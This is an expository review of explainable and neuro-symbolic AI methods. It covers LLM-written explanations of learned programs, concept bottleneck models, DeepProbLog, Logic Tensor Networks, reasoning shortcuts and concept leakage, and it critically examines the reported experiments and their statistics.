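Researchers wrote the explanation templates for the Island Game and sorting studies by hand, which is slow work to repeat for every new task. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to do most of this work. The task was to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible. If there are eight such gates, a test that separates four from the other four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields only about 0.54 bits.

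An ILP program learned this strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. The explanations then went through three stages:

1. Two language models trained on computer code described the learned programs in plain English.
2. Another language model combined the descriptions into one explanation.
3. Three language models rated the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth.

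The judges rated these explanations higher than ones a language model wrote directly from programs with meaningless names. When the researchers applied the same process to the Island Game and merge sort, the judges also preferred its explanations to the old handwritten templates. The researchers then checked the top quarter of the circuit explanations themselves before choosing one for each of three lessons. For the lesson on dividing the suspects, other high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the judges evidently didn't penalise enough.

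The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Among the remaining 144 people, 40 learned alone, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read brief explanations by experts. All of them trained on circuits. The test also included two tasks in which the same halving strategy works, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Participants chose only the first check to make, and their score depended on how much information it would yield.

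In their preregistered main analysis, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The high ratings had not predicted what people would learn. The experts' explanations did not help overall either, so the problem was not confined to language models.

The researchers then looked at smaller groups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone (p = 0.046) and those with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). For lists, the experts' explanations had an advantage among people who started well and read for longer. For pipes, they had an advantage on the harder questions among people who started well and read quickly, but the difference from learning alone was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

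Ai and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and the evidence is probably weak. The 144 participants can be divided in many ways by starting score, reading time and question difficulty, and some of those divisions will show a difference by chance. The researchers corrected for some of these comparisons, but it is still odd that the benefit is associated with slow reading in one task and fast reading in another.

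Ai and colleagues attribute the pattern to cognitive load, the demand that a task or text places on a person's limited working memory. The experts' texts were short and kept to the central decision rule, while the language models' texts were longer. The judges were supposed to value concision as well as depth and detail, and Ai and colleagues think that these criteria did not penalise the extra complexity. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because length and authorship changed together. Having experts write a long version, or language models a short one, would separate the two.

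### Leaving out details and grouping them

A program can also simplify the reasoning before anyone puts it into words. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, did this with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a user describes a problem and a solver finds the solutions. The user often writes rules that generate candidate solutions, along with constraints that reject the bad ones. In a block-stacking problem, for example, one rule has the solver choose exactly one action at each step, and constraints reject any plan that moves a block with another on top of it or misses the goal. Each candidate that meets all the constraints is an answer set, a collection of statements that the rules support.

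Answer set programs can also draw conclusions from a lack of evidence. A rule might state that a block stays where it is unless there is evidence that it has moved. If a new fact shows that the block has moved, the solver withdraws the conclusion that it stayed put. Plain Horn clauses cannot do this, because adding a fact never removes anything they entail.

A tool named xclingo shows which rules led to a conclusion, as MYCIN's explanations did. But its traces can contain details that make no difference. Saribatur and colleagues illustrate this with a small program about flowers:

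*needs_water* if *lives_in_water*
*needs_water* if *lives_in_mud*
*scent* if *spiky* and *needs_water* and *large_head*

Suppose that the program has to classify only three flowers, all with spiky leaves. One lives in water and has a large head, one lives in mud and has a small head, and one lives in sand and has a large head. Spikiness doesn't distinguish them, so the simplified program leaves it out (removal). Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so it replaces them with "water or mud" (clustering). The result is:

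*needs_water* if *lives_in_water_or_mud*
*scent* if *needs_water* and *large_head*

The simplification is acceptable if the short program gives the same answer as the long one for every flower in the set, after the same details are removed from both answers. This guarantees agreement only within that set. If someone later finds a smooth-leaved flower with a large head growing in water, the short program predicts a scent and the long one does not, so the short program is easier to read but no longer explains the long one faithfully.

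To test these explanations on people, the researchers designed rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. No program had learned the rules from data, so the study tests the form of an explanation rather than Michie's whole idea. For each domain, participants studied two examples of the target class, such as slow-growing cacti, with an explanation of each. They then classified six new cases without explanations. One group read the full traces, and the others read traces with details removed, details grouped, or both.

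The paper reports 99 participants, although its four groups add up to 97. Random assignment left the groups very uneven, with 19 people for full traces, 19 for grouping, 15 for removal and 44 for the combination. Accuracy was higher with grouping (p = 0.009) and with the combination (p = 0.016) than with full traces.

These p-values seem to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, so the strictest common correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither result meets that threshold. The benefit may also have come from extra information rather than simplicity. A full trace for a flower in water mentions only water, but "water or mud" also tells the reader how to classify a flower in mud.

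Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details saves effort, because people answered faster. The group with both simplifications was faster than the group with full traces (p = 0.018) and the group with grouping alone (p = 0.017), but no other differences in speed were significant. The second comparison suggests that removing irrelevant details speeds people up when the remaining details are already grouped, since the two groups differed only in whether the irrelevant details were removed. Removal alone produced no significant gain in speed over the full traces, but that group had only 15 people, so the study can't show whether it would.

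Participants were also better at recognising members of a class (82 per cent correct) than at rejecting non-members (70 per cent), perhaps because every example they had studied was a member. Neither their confidence nor their ratings of how useful the explanations were differed significantly between the four groups, so participants' opinions alone gave no reason to prefer any of the four.

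## How can a neural network be made to reason through named concepts?

The explanations of flowers and cacti used properties such as "spiky", which the researchers had written down in advance. An x-ray comes with no such list of properties, so a rule about bone spurs can't be applied until something has found them. Neural networks are good at finding things in images, so researchers use a network for the first of two steps. It turns the raw input into probabilities for concepts, which are named properties that people understand, such as "has a bone spur" or "is the digit 7". The second step derives the answer from those concepts alone, ideally in a way that a person can read.

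The network *g* maps the input *x* to concept values, and the second step *f* uses only those values to compute the prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)). Anyone who knows the values therefore knows everything that *f* used. The second step can be a weighted sum, a logic program or a formula that the system learns.

### Correcting the reading of an x-ray

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to build such a model. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron for each concept, and train each neuron to match labels that people have supplied. In joint training, the program minimises

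(error on the answer) + λ × (total error on the concepts)

where a larger λ gives the concepts more weight. The two steps can also learn separately, with *f* learning from the true concepts instead of the network's predictions.

One of their tasks was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also assess, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to tell apart 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

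| Model | Typical error in the arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts, separate training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using concepts lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points on the birds but did not lower it on the x-rays. One concept model also needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the standard network. This reduced labour less than it reduced the number of images, because every training image needed ten extra labels. There was no comparable reduction in training images for the birds.

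The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change the concept's value, and *f* then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's values with recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This shows that correct concepts improve the model's grades, but no radiologist took part, so the test doesn't show whether doctors would notice which concepts are wrong.

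A correction also applies only to the model, which can rely on clues that don't cause the outcome, as a credit model can. If swelling is such a clue, correcting a wrong value for it may make the model's grade more accurate, but reducing the patient's swelling would not treat the arthritis.

Correcting the predicted concepts does not always help. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-rays, so that training almost ignored the concept labels, replacing the predictions with the true concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. The neurons no longer matched their names well, and *f* had learned to rely on what they represented instead.

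In the x-ray model, the second step was also hard to read, because *f* was a small neural network with three layers. A doctor could read and edit the concepts but not the rule that combined them. Koh and colleagues tried a weighted sum instead, which is much easier to read. It was about as accurate as the network before any corrections, but corrections improved it less, and the researchers could not explain why.

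Researchers could also try to find concepts in an ordinary network after it has been trained. Koh and colleagues did this by fitting simple formulas to predict each concept from the network's internal values. The formulas got 9 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the concept models. Even an accurate formula would be a post-hoc explanation, because changing the formula's output would not change the network's answer.

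### Concepts that nobody labelled

Most image collections have no concept labels, and experts are expensive. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the experts with two existing models, the language model GPT-3 and CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter removes long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to the name of a class, since "it looks like a lemon" would not explain why something is a lemon.
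2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
3. The program trains a new layer on top of an existing network so that each neuron's output follows CLIP's scores for one concept. It drops any concept that the layer can't reproduce well.
4. The program fits a weighted sum from concepts to classes, with only about 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each class.

On ImageNet, a standard collection with over a million training photographs, the resulting network used 4,505 concepts and classified 72.0 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the original network. A version with the same limit on the number of weights but no concepts reached 74.4 per cent, so part of the loss came from that limit. Across five datasets, the method reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 5 percentage points.

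An explanation with 30 weighted concepts is still long, though a program can show only the few with the largest weights. The labels may also contain errors that nobody checks for. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such a model may inherit mismatches between names and meanings from the models that supplied its concepts.

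Concepts from a language model seem to help most when examples are scarce. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports that with one training image per class, its concept model was 11.7 per cent more accurate than a linear probe, a single layer trained on another network's features. With more images, the two were comparable. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, 2024) nevertheless counts this model among those less accurate than their black-box counterparts. Both claims can be true, because a linear probe may be easier to beat than a network trained in full.

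Tan also complains that users can't change the list of concepts in these models without training a new model. Later designs address other limits. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method that needs neither CLIP nor human labels. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticises the original label-free method for describing everything at one level of abstraction.

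### Adding two handwritten digits

A weighted sum can't express every way of combining concepts. DeepProbLog uses a logic program for the second step. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, illustrate it with a program that adds two handwritten digits. A network looks at an image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. These probabilities belong to a predicate, *digit*, which an ordinary rule can use:

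*addition(X, Y, Z)* if *digit(X, N₁)* and *digit(Y, N₂)* and *Z* = *N₁* + *N₂*

Here X and Y are images and Z is a number. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. It gives the second image 0.7 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 1. There are four possible readings:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability of this reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3 |
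| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 3 |

Two readings add up to 3, so the probability of 3 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the program answers 3. The reading (1, 2) contributes 0.56, or about 90 per cent of this probability. The program can therefore explain its answer as "3, mainly because the first digit is a 1 and the second is a 2". This explanation is faithful to the calculation and easy to check.

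The user can also see where to intervene. If she can see that the first digit is a 2, she sets the probability of that digit being 2 to 1. The sum is then 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so the answer changes from 3 to 4 without any retraining.

The trace doesn't explain why the network gave the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1. The network might have recognised the stroke of the pen or reacted to a smudge, and the trace would be the same. Marra and colleagues make this point about neuro-symbolic systems in general. The explanation is faithful to the symbolic step, but a neural network still performs the step from pixels to symbols, and explaining that step takes other methods, such as tracing the calculations inside the network. In a medical system, most of the mistakes might happen in that unexplained step.

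Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 assumes that the two readings are independent. This is reasonable for separate digits but less so for bone spurs and a narrow joint, since a patient with one may be more likely to have the other. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause.

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, show that 26 systems can use versions of the same calculation. When the number of readings is finite, it is

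*F*(φ) = sum over all readings ω of *l*(φ, ω) × *b*(φ, ω)

In the digit example, φ is the statement "the sum is 3" and ω is a pair of digits. The logic function *l* is 1 if the pair adds up to 3 and 0 otherwise, and the belief function *b* is the probability of the pair.

### Learning digits from their sums

The rule also helps in training. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. If the sum of the two images above is 3, the reading (1, 2) has a 90 per cent share of the total probability of that sum. Training therefore pushes the first image's probability of being a 1 from 0.8 towards 0.9, and the second image's probability of being a 2 from 0.7 towards 0.9. The program recalculates these shares as the network changes. For comparison, the researchers trained a plain network to predict the sum directly from both images.

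| Training pairs | Plain network, correct sums | DeepProbLog, correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog has a larger advantage with less data because its network has to learn to recognise only ten digits, while the plain network has to learn a hundred combinations of them. With 300 pairs, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

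The digit recogniser also works in other programs. The program for adding two-digit numbers in *DeepProbLog* (2018) has a rule that takes the digits in order, multiplying the total so far by ten before adding each one. Manhaeve and colleagues put the network trained on single digits into such a program, and it got 93.4 per cent of the sums right without further training. A plain network trained on 15,000 pairs of two-digit numbers got 60.9 per cent.

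These are large gains, but DeepProbLog was given a complete and correct definition of addition, which the plain network had to learn. Few practical problems have a rule that good. Correct sums also don't guarantee that the network's symbols have their intended meanings.

Results on realistic data are more mixed. One system that Delvecchio and colleagues reviewed detects misinformation that combines text with pictures. It estimates the probabilities that someone manipulated the image, that the image and text disagree, and that the image comes from another context. A rule then classifies the item as fake if any of the three is true. A reader can see which of the three led to the classification, but the system was a few points less accurate than a black-box alternative. Delvecchio and colleagues think the alternative's newer vision model was probably responsible. If so, the gap is only weak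 evidence that using the rule reduces accuracy.

### Rules that only shape the training

Logic can also guide a network during training without being used when the network runs. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework that is often used this way. The framework uses fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth like the ones Belle described. Each predicate is a function, usually a neural network, that outputs a degree of truth from 0 to 1.

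Take the rule "every spaniel is a dog", and a photograph for which the network gives "spaniel" 0.9 and "dog" 0.6. In one kind of fuzzy logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth of "if A then B" is

min(1, 1 − A + B)

so the rule is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7 for this photograph. The program combines the degrees for many photographs with a kind of average, which gives the truth of "every". Training then adjusts the network to bring the result closer to 1. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this as turning logical constraints into a loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

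The photographs don't need labels, so a rule can provide information when labelled data are scarce. The program can satisfy this rule by raising "dog" or by lowering "spaniel". The rule doesn't determine which is right, but labels on some of the photographs can.

The designer also has to choose a fuzzy logic. *LTNtorch* (2024), which describes a software library for these networks, lists three, and they can give very different results. For Belle's red cube, a network gave "cube" 0.6 and "red" 0.4. Gödel logic takes the lower value, so "cube and red" gets 0.4. Product logic multiplies the two values, which gives 0.24. Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1, which gives 0.

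These degrees need not be probabilities. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule "if happy, then coffee or a publication". If "happy" is 1 and the other two are 0.5 each, the Łukasiewicz version of the rule has a truth degree of 1, because "or" adds the two 0.5s. If the same numbers are probabilities of independent events, there is a 25 per cent chance of having neither coffee nor a publication, so the rule holds with a probability of 75 per cent. A user who reads a fuzzy 1 as certainty would be mistaken.

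Once training ends, a network of this kind can run without its rules. It might give a new photograph 0.9 for "spaniel" and 0.3 for "dog", with nothing to prevent the inconsistency. The rule influenced the weights but took no part in computing this answer, so there is no trace to inspect, and printing the rule beside the answer would not be a faithful explanation. Marra and colleagues also distinguish between encouraging a model to obey a constraint and enforcing it. A penalty during training can't guarantee that the model will obey the rule on future inputs, whereas a separate layer that checks each output can enforce the rule and record what it did.

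Badreddine and colleagues allow users to query a formula after training. The result measures how well the network's outputs satisfy the formula, not whether the formula follows from the rules. They therefore also define a test by refutation, which looks for a way to satisfy the rules while making the formula false. In a worked example, this test identified logical consequences better than querying the trained network did. Their demonstrations are deliberately simple and cover tasks from classification to clustering, so they show the variety of tasks the framework can handle more than its accuracy on difficult problems.

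### Reading a formula off a network

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks usually start with rules written by people. A Logic Explained Network instead learns how concepts combine and then expresses the result as a formula. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the network's inputs be concepts that people understand. These concepts may come from another network that processes an image. Training favours simple structures to keep the formulas short.

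According to *LogicCBMs* (2025), the formula comes from a truth table that the method builds after training. The program rounds each concept to yes or no and records what the network predicts for each combination. An invented network that looks for wolves might give this table:

| Snow | Trees | Grey fur | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wolf |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wolf |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not wolf |
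| No | Yes | Yes | Not wolf |

The two "wolf" rows give the formula "(snow and trees and grey fur) or (snow and trees and no grey fur)". Fur makes no difference, so this simplifies to "snow and trees". Ciravegna and colleagues use this formula as an example of an explanation that reveals a bias in the training pictures, which led the network to learn to recognise the places where people photograph wolves.

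*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) formally defines the aim as a formula that is true exactly when the network predicts the class, for every combination of concepts under consideration. Rounding can prevent this. If one picture scores 0.55 for snow and another 0.95, both become "yes", but the network may predict a wolf only for the second. No formula based on the rounded values can match both predictions. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the formula and the network agree on new cases, as with other extracted rules.

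Ciravegna and colleagues report that these networks can classify better than decision trees and lists of rules while giving more compact explanations. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, added a criterion that picks out the most relevant concepts automatically. In four case studies, ranging from clinical data to images, they report that their networks were more accurate than other readable models and about as accurate as black boxes. A compact formula should be easier to follow, but the experiments with machine-learned rules give reason to test this on people.

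A Logic Explained Network can also imitate an existing black box, and its formulas are then post-hoc explanations of that model. *LogicCBMs* instead builds trainable logic into a concept model, so the classification itself passes through the logic. A user can then read the step that produced the answer without relying on a table made afterwards.

### The cost of considering every reading

Keeping the logic at run time takes computing power. Two images of digits have 100 possible readings, but two four-digit numbers have 100 million. DeepProbLog avoids much of this work by first discarding readings that can't affect the answer. If the question is whether two digits add up to 1, it keeps only 0 and 1 as possible values for each digit. It then turns the remaining rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which can reuse intermediate results.

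Manhaeve and colleagues report that, for the single-digit problem, preparing the circuit took 0.01 seconds per example and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For their largest program, a simplified game of poker, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Preparation is the slower step, but the program can reuse a circuit when only the probabilities change, so the single-digit examples need only 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

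Reuse doesn't help if the circuit is too big to build. Marra and colleagues note that its size can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case. But they object to the conclusion that neuro-symbolic systems can't scale, because many problems have a structure that makes them easier and an approximate answer is often enough.

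Some methods stop early and report bounds on the exact probability. In the digit example, the reading (1, 2) alone shows that the probability of 3 is at least 0.56. That is more than half, so 3 must be the most probable sum, and the program can answer without checking the other readings. If it also rules out (1, 1), the probability of 3 is at most 0.76. The user still gets a trace containing the most important reading, plus a limit on how much the skipped readings could change the probability.

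Other methods speed up the same calculation. KLay rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once, although someone still has to build the circuit. A-NeSI instead trains neural networks to approximate the result, using examples that the symbolic program generates. Repeated questions then take less computation, but the probability is a network's estimate of what the rules would give, and a user can't check it by adding up the readings.

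## Do a network's symbols mean what their names say?

DeepProbLog can explain a sum by listing the digits it read, but this explanation is good only if its symbol for 1 responds to pictures of a 1. If people label only the sums, training does not check this directly. A neuro-symbolic system takes a reasoning shortcut when it gets right answers using symbols that do not have their intended meaning.

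Take two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The system has to compute their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the training data contain only these answers, and the network learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
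| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every digit but still gets every answer right. The table covers all the possible inputs, so more data of the same kind can't expose the mistake.

Marra and colleagues describe a more destructive shortcut. A system receives three images of digits, without their values, and the rule that the first digit plus the second must equal the third. A network that calls every image 0 always satisfies the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. Swapping the names of the two symbols would repair the exclusive-or network, but renaming can't repair this one because the network doesn't distinguish a 3 from an 8.

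### Pedestrians as red lights

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) describe a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car's network learns to turn on the concept "red light" for both. The car still stops whenever it should, even on a set of training pictures that includes every combination of lights and pedestrians. But when it stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, its explanation is "there is a red light". This explanation is easy to understand and faithful to the logical step, but it describes the road incorrectly.

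Suppose the manufacturer reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule that lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance may now drive on when a pedestrian is in front of it. The new rule is correct, but it relies on distinguishing red lights from pedestrians, which the network never learned to do.

### Counting the wrong meanings

Marconato and colleagues worked out how many shortcuts a task allows. Write *g* for the true concepts in an input, α(*g*) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network is always right in training if

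β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

The intended α leaves every *g* unchanged. Any other α that meets the condition is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is the number of solutions minus one. The count covers only networks that give a single reading rather than spreading probability over several.

In the exclusive-or task, a network that sees both digit images together can read each of the four possible pairs as either of the two pairs that give the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 solutions, 15 of which are shortcuts because they misread at least one pair. If one network reads each image separately, it can read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, or call everything 0 or everything 1. Only the first two always give the right answer, so swapping the digits is the only shortcut left.

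Whether a network can swap 0 and 1 and still answer correctly also depends on the rule. If the answer is the sum instead of the exclusive-or, swapping them gives wrong answers, because two 0s add up to 0 and two 1s to 2. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a more general proof about networks that read each part of the input separately. Roughly, if every repeated value, such as two 3s, gives a different answer, then learning the answers well enough also forces the network to learn the concepts. Adding two digits meets this condition.

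The training data must still include enough combinations. If they contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could classify 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The image of a 5 must now mean 5, so 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3. With the 3 known, 3 + 2 = 5 determines the 2.

The count also depends on the training objective, for example on whether it rewards anything besides right answers. For DeepProbLog and some similar systems, theorists have proved that if the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. The proof assumes that each image has one definite set of concepts and that each set has one answer. Blurred or ambiguous images may not meet these assumptions.

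Anyone who knows the rules and the combinations in the data can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss writes the conditions as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead presents a check for whether any shortcut exists, and traces shortcuts to symmetries, where concepts can be swapped without breaking the rules. These symmetries are hard to measure on realistic tasks. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that a published definition gives wrong and unstable results when concepts have different numbers of possible values, as colours and shapes often do.

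### How often networks take them

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut that exists. In a 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system until they had 30 near-perfect runs of each, and counted the runs that had learned a shortcut. They tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss, which penalises a network in training for outputs that break the rules. The data contained every possible combination of concepts.

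| System | Exclusive-or of three bits | Adding two digits | Either task, with each input read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Reading inputs separately didn't help when combinations were missing from the training data. In another test, the three systems learned addition from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with even digits and eight with odd ones. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits.

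The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Trained only on the actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Even a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3 on concepts, because the concepts are hard to recognise and some of the labels were wrong, so shortcuts explain at most part of DeepProbLog's low concept score. But for certain actions, DeepProbLog gave every scene the same set of concepts, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce.

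*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks of this kind and concludes that learning good concepts is "far-from-solved" for both neural and neuro-symbolic models. Researchers often choose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results show that the fault arises easily under ordinary training but don't establish how many systems in use have it.

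### When a correct concept carries a hidden message

A concept can be accurate and still give an incomplete reason. Suppose two equally common species of bird both have yellow bellies, so a yellow belly doesn't help tell them apart. A network might still score "yellow belly" at 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for the other because their beaks differ. The second step can then separate them with a cutoff of 0.85. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but the displayed reason, "yellow belly", leaves out the beak.

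This fault is concept leakage. One way to measure it is

information about the label in the concept's score − information about the label in its true value

For the two species, the true value contains no information about the label and the score contains one bit, so the leakage is one bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted concepts must contain extra information.

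*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, or extra information about the label, in four designs, each trained once. The average was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic design, and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and so has more room for extra information. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

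The measurements are also less certain than their three decimal places imply. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*) tested their own measure mostly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

Rounding each concept to yes or no before the second step would remove the message about the beak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this fix ad hoc. Rounding can also make the model less accurate, because the extra information may be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some models deliberately include a bypass that sends other information from the image to the second step. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), such models can become much less accurate if they have to rely on the concepts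 alone. A developer might reasonably keep the bypass, but should then tell users that the listed concepts are only part of the reason for a prediction.

### Paying for the right meanings

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy for shortcuts. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. On the driving scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Pretrained models can supply labels with less human effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

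A few labels may be enough to give concepts their intended meaning if the network uses them as reference points. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) has the network identify concepts by how close an image is to labelled examples in its internal representation. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on addition with even and odd pairs, and from 25 to 94 on a task about patterns of shapes. The gain depends on images of the same concept clustering together, which is more likely for handwritten digits than for "the road is clear".

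Training on several tasks at once can also rule out wrong meanings. The three systems had concept scores of about 0 when they learned only to add a few pairs of digits, and between 98 and 99.8 when they learned to both add and multiply the same pairs. The sums and products of just two pairs, 4 and 5 and 3 and 2, are not quite enough to leave only the intended reading, although the overview claims they are. A network that swaps 4 and 5 would still get 9 and 20. Including the pair 5 and 3 would leave only the intended reading. Each extra task needs its own labels, and a useful second task may be hard to find.

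Sometimes an extra rule can do the same job. A light can't be red and green at once, but a pedestrian can cross while the light is green. A rule that excludes "red and green" would expose the driving shortcut, provided that the data include a pedestrian crossing on green. The addition example has no missing rule of this kind. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses knowledge about how concepts relate to each other as a preference during training. The system then needs no concept labels, but someone still has to supply that knowledge. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead encode rules and constraints together in one matrix, and report that how a system connects its rules to the network strongly affects shortcuts.

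Reconstruction needs no new labels or rules. A second network tries to redraw the input from the concepts and from details such as handwriting style. It can't do this well if the first network labels every digit 0, so reconstruction discourages shortcuts that merge concepts. It doesn't prevent swaps, because if the first network always labels a 0 as "1", the second can learn to draw a 0 for that label. On addition with even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Adding concept labels and a penalty for using too few concepts raised the score to 96.2. Reconstruction is also much harder for street scenes than for single digits.

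### Networks that disagree, and users who correct them

If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks to reach the right answers through different concepts, then averages their concept probabilities. One network may mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse, but both classify green lights the same way. The average therefore gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Five to ten networks were enough in the experiments, but training time grows in proportion to their number.

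A single network that treats its concepts as independent usually can't represent this uncertainty. For the images 1 and 0, the exclusive-or system should give the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. If the network gives each image a separate 50 per cent chance of being a 1, then (0, 0) and (1, 1) get 0.25 each, so half the probability goes to the wrong answer. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one network that predicts the concepts in steps, so later readings can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as the ensemble's.

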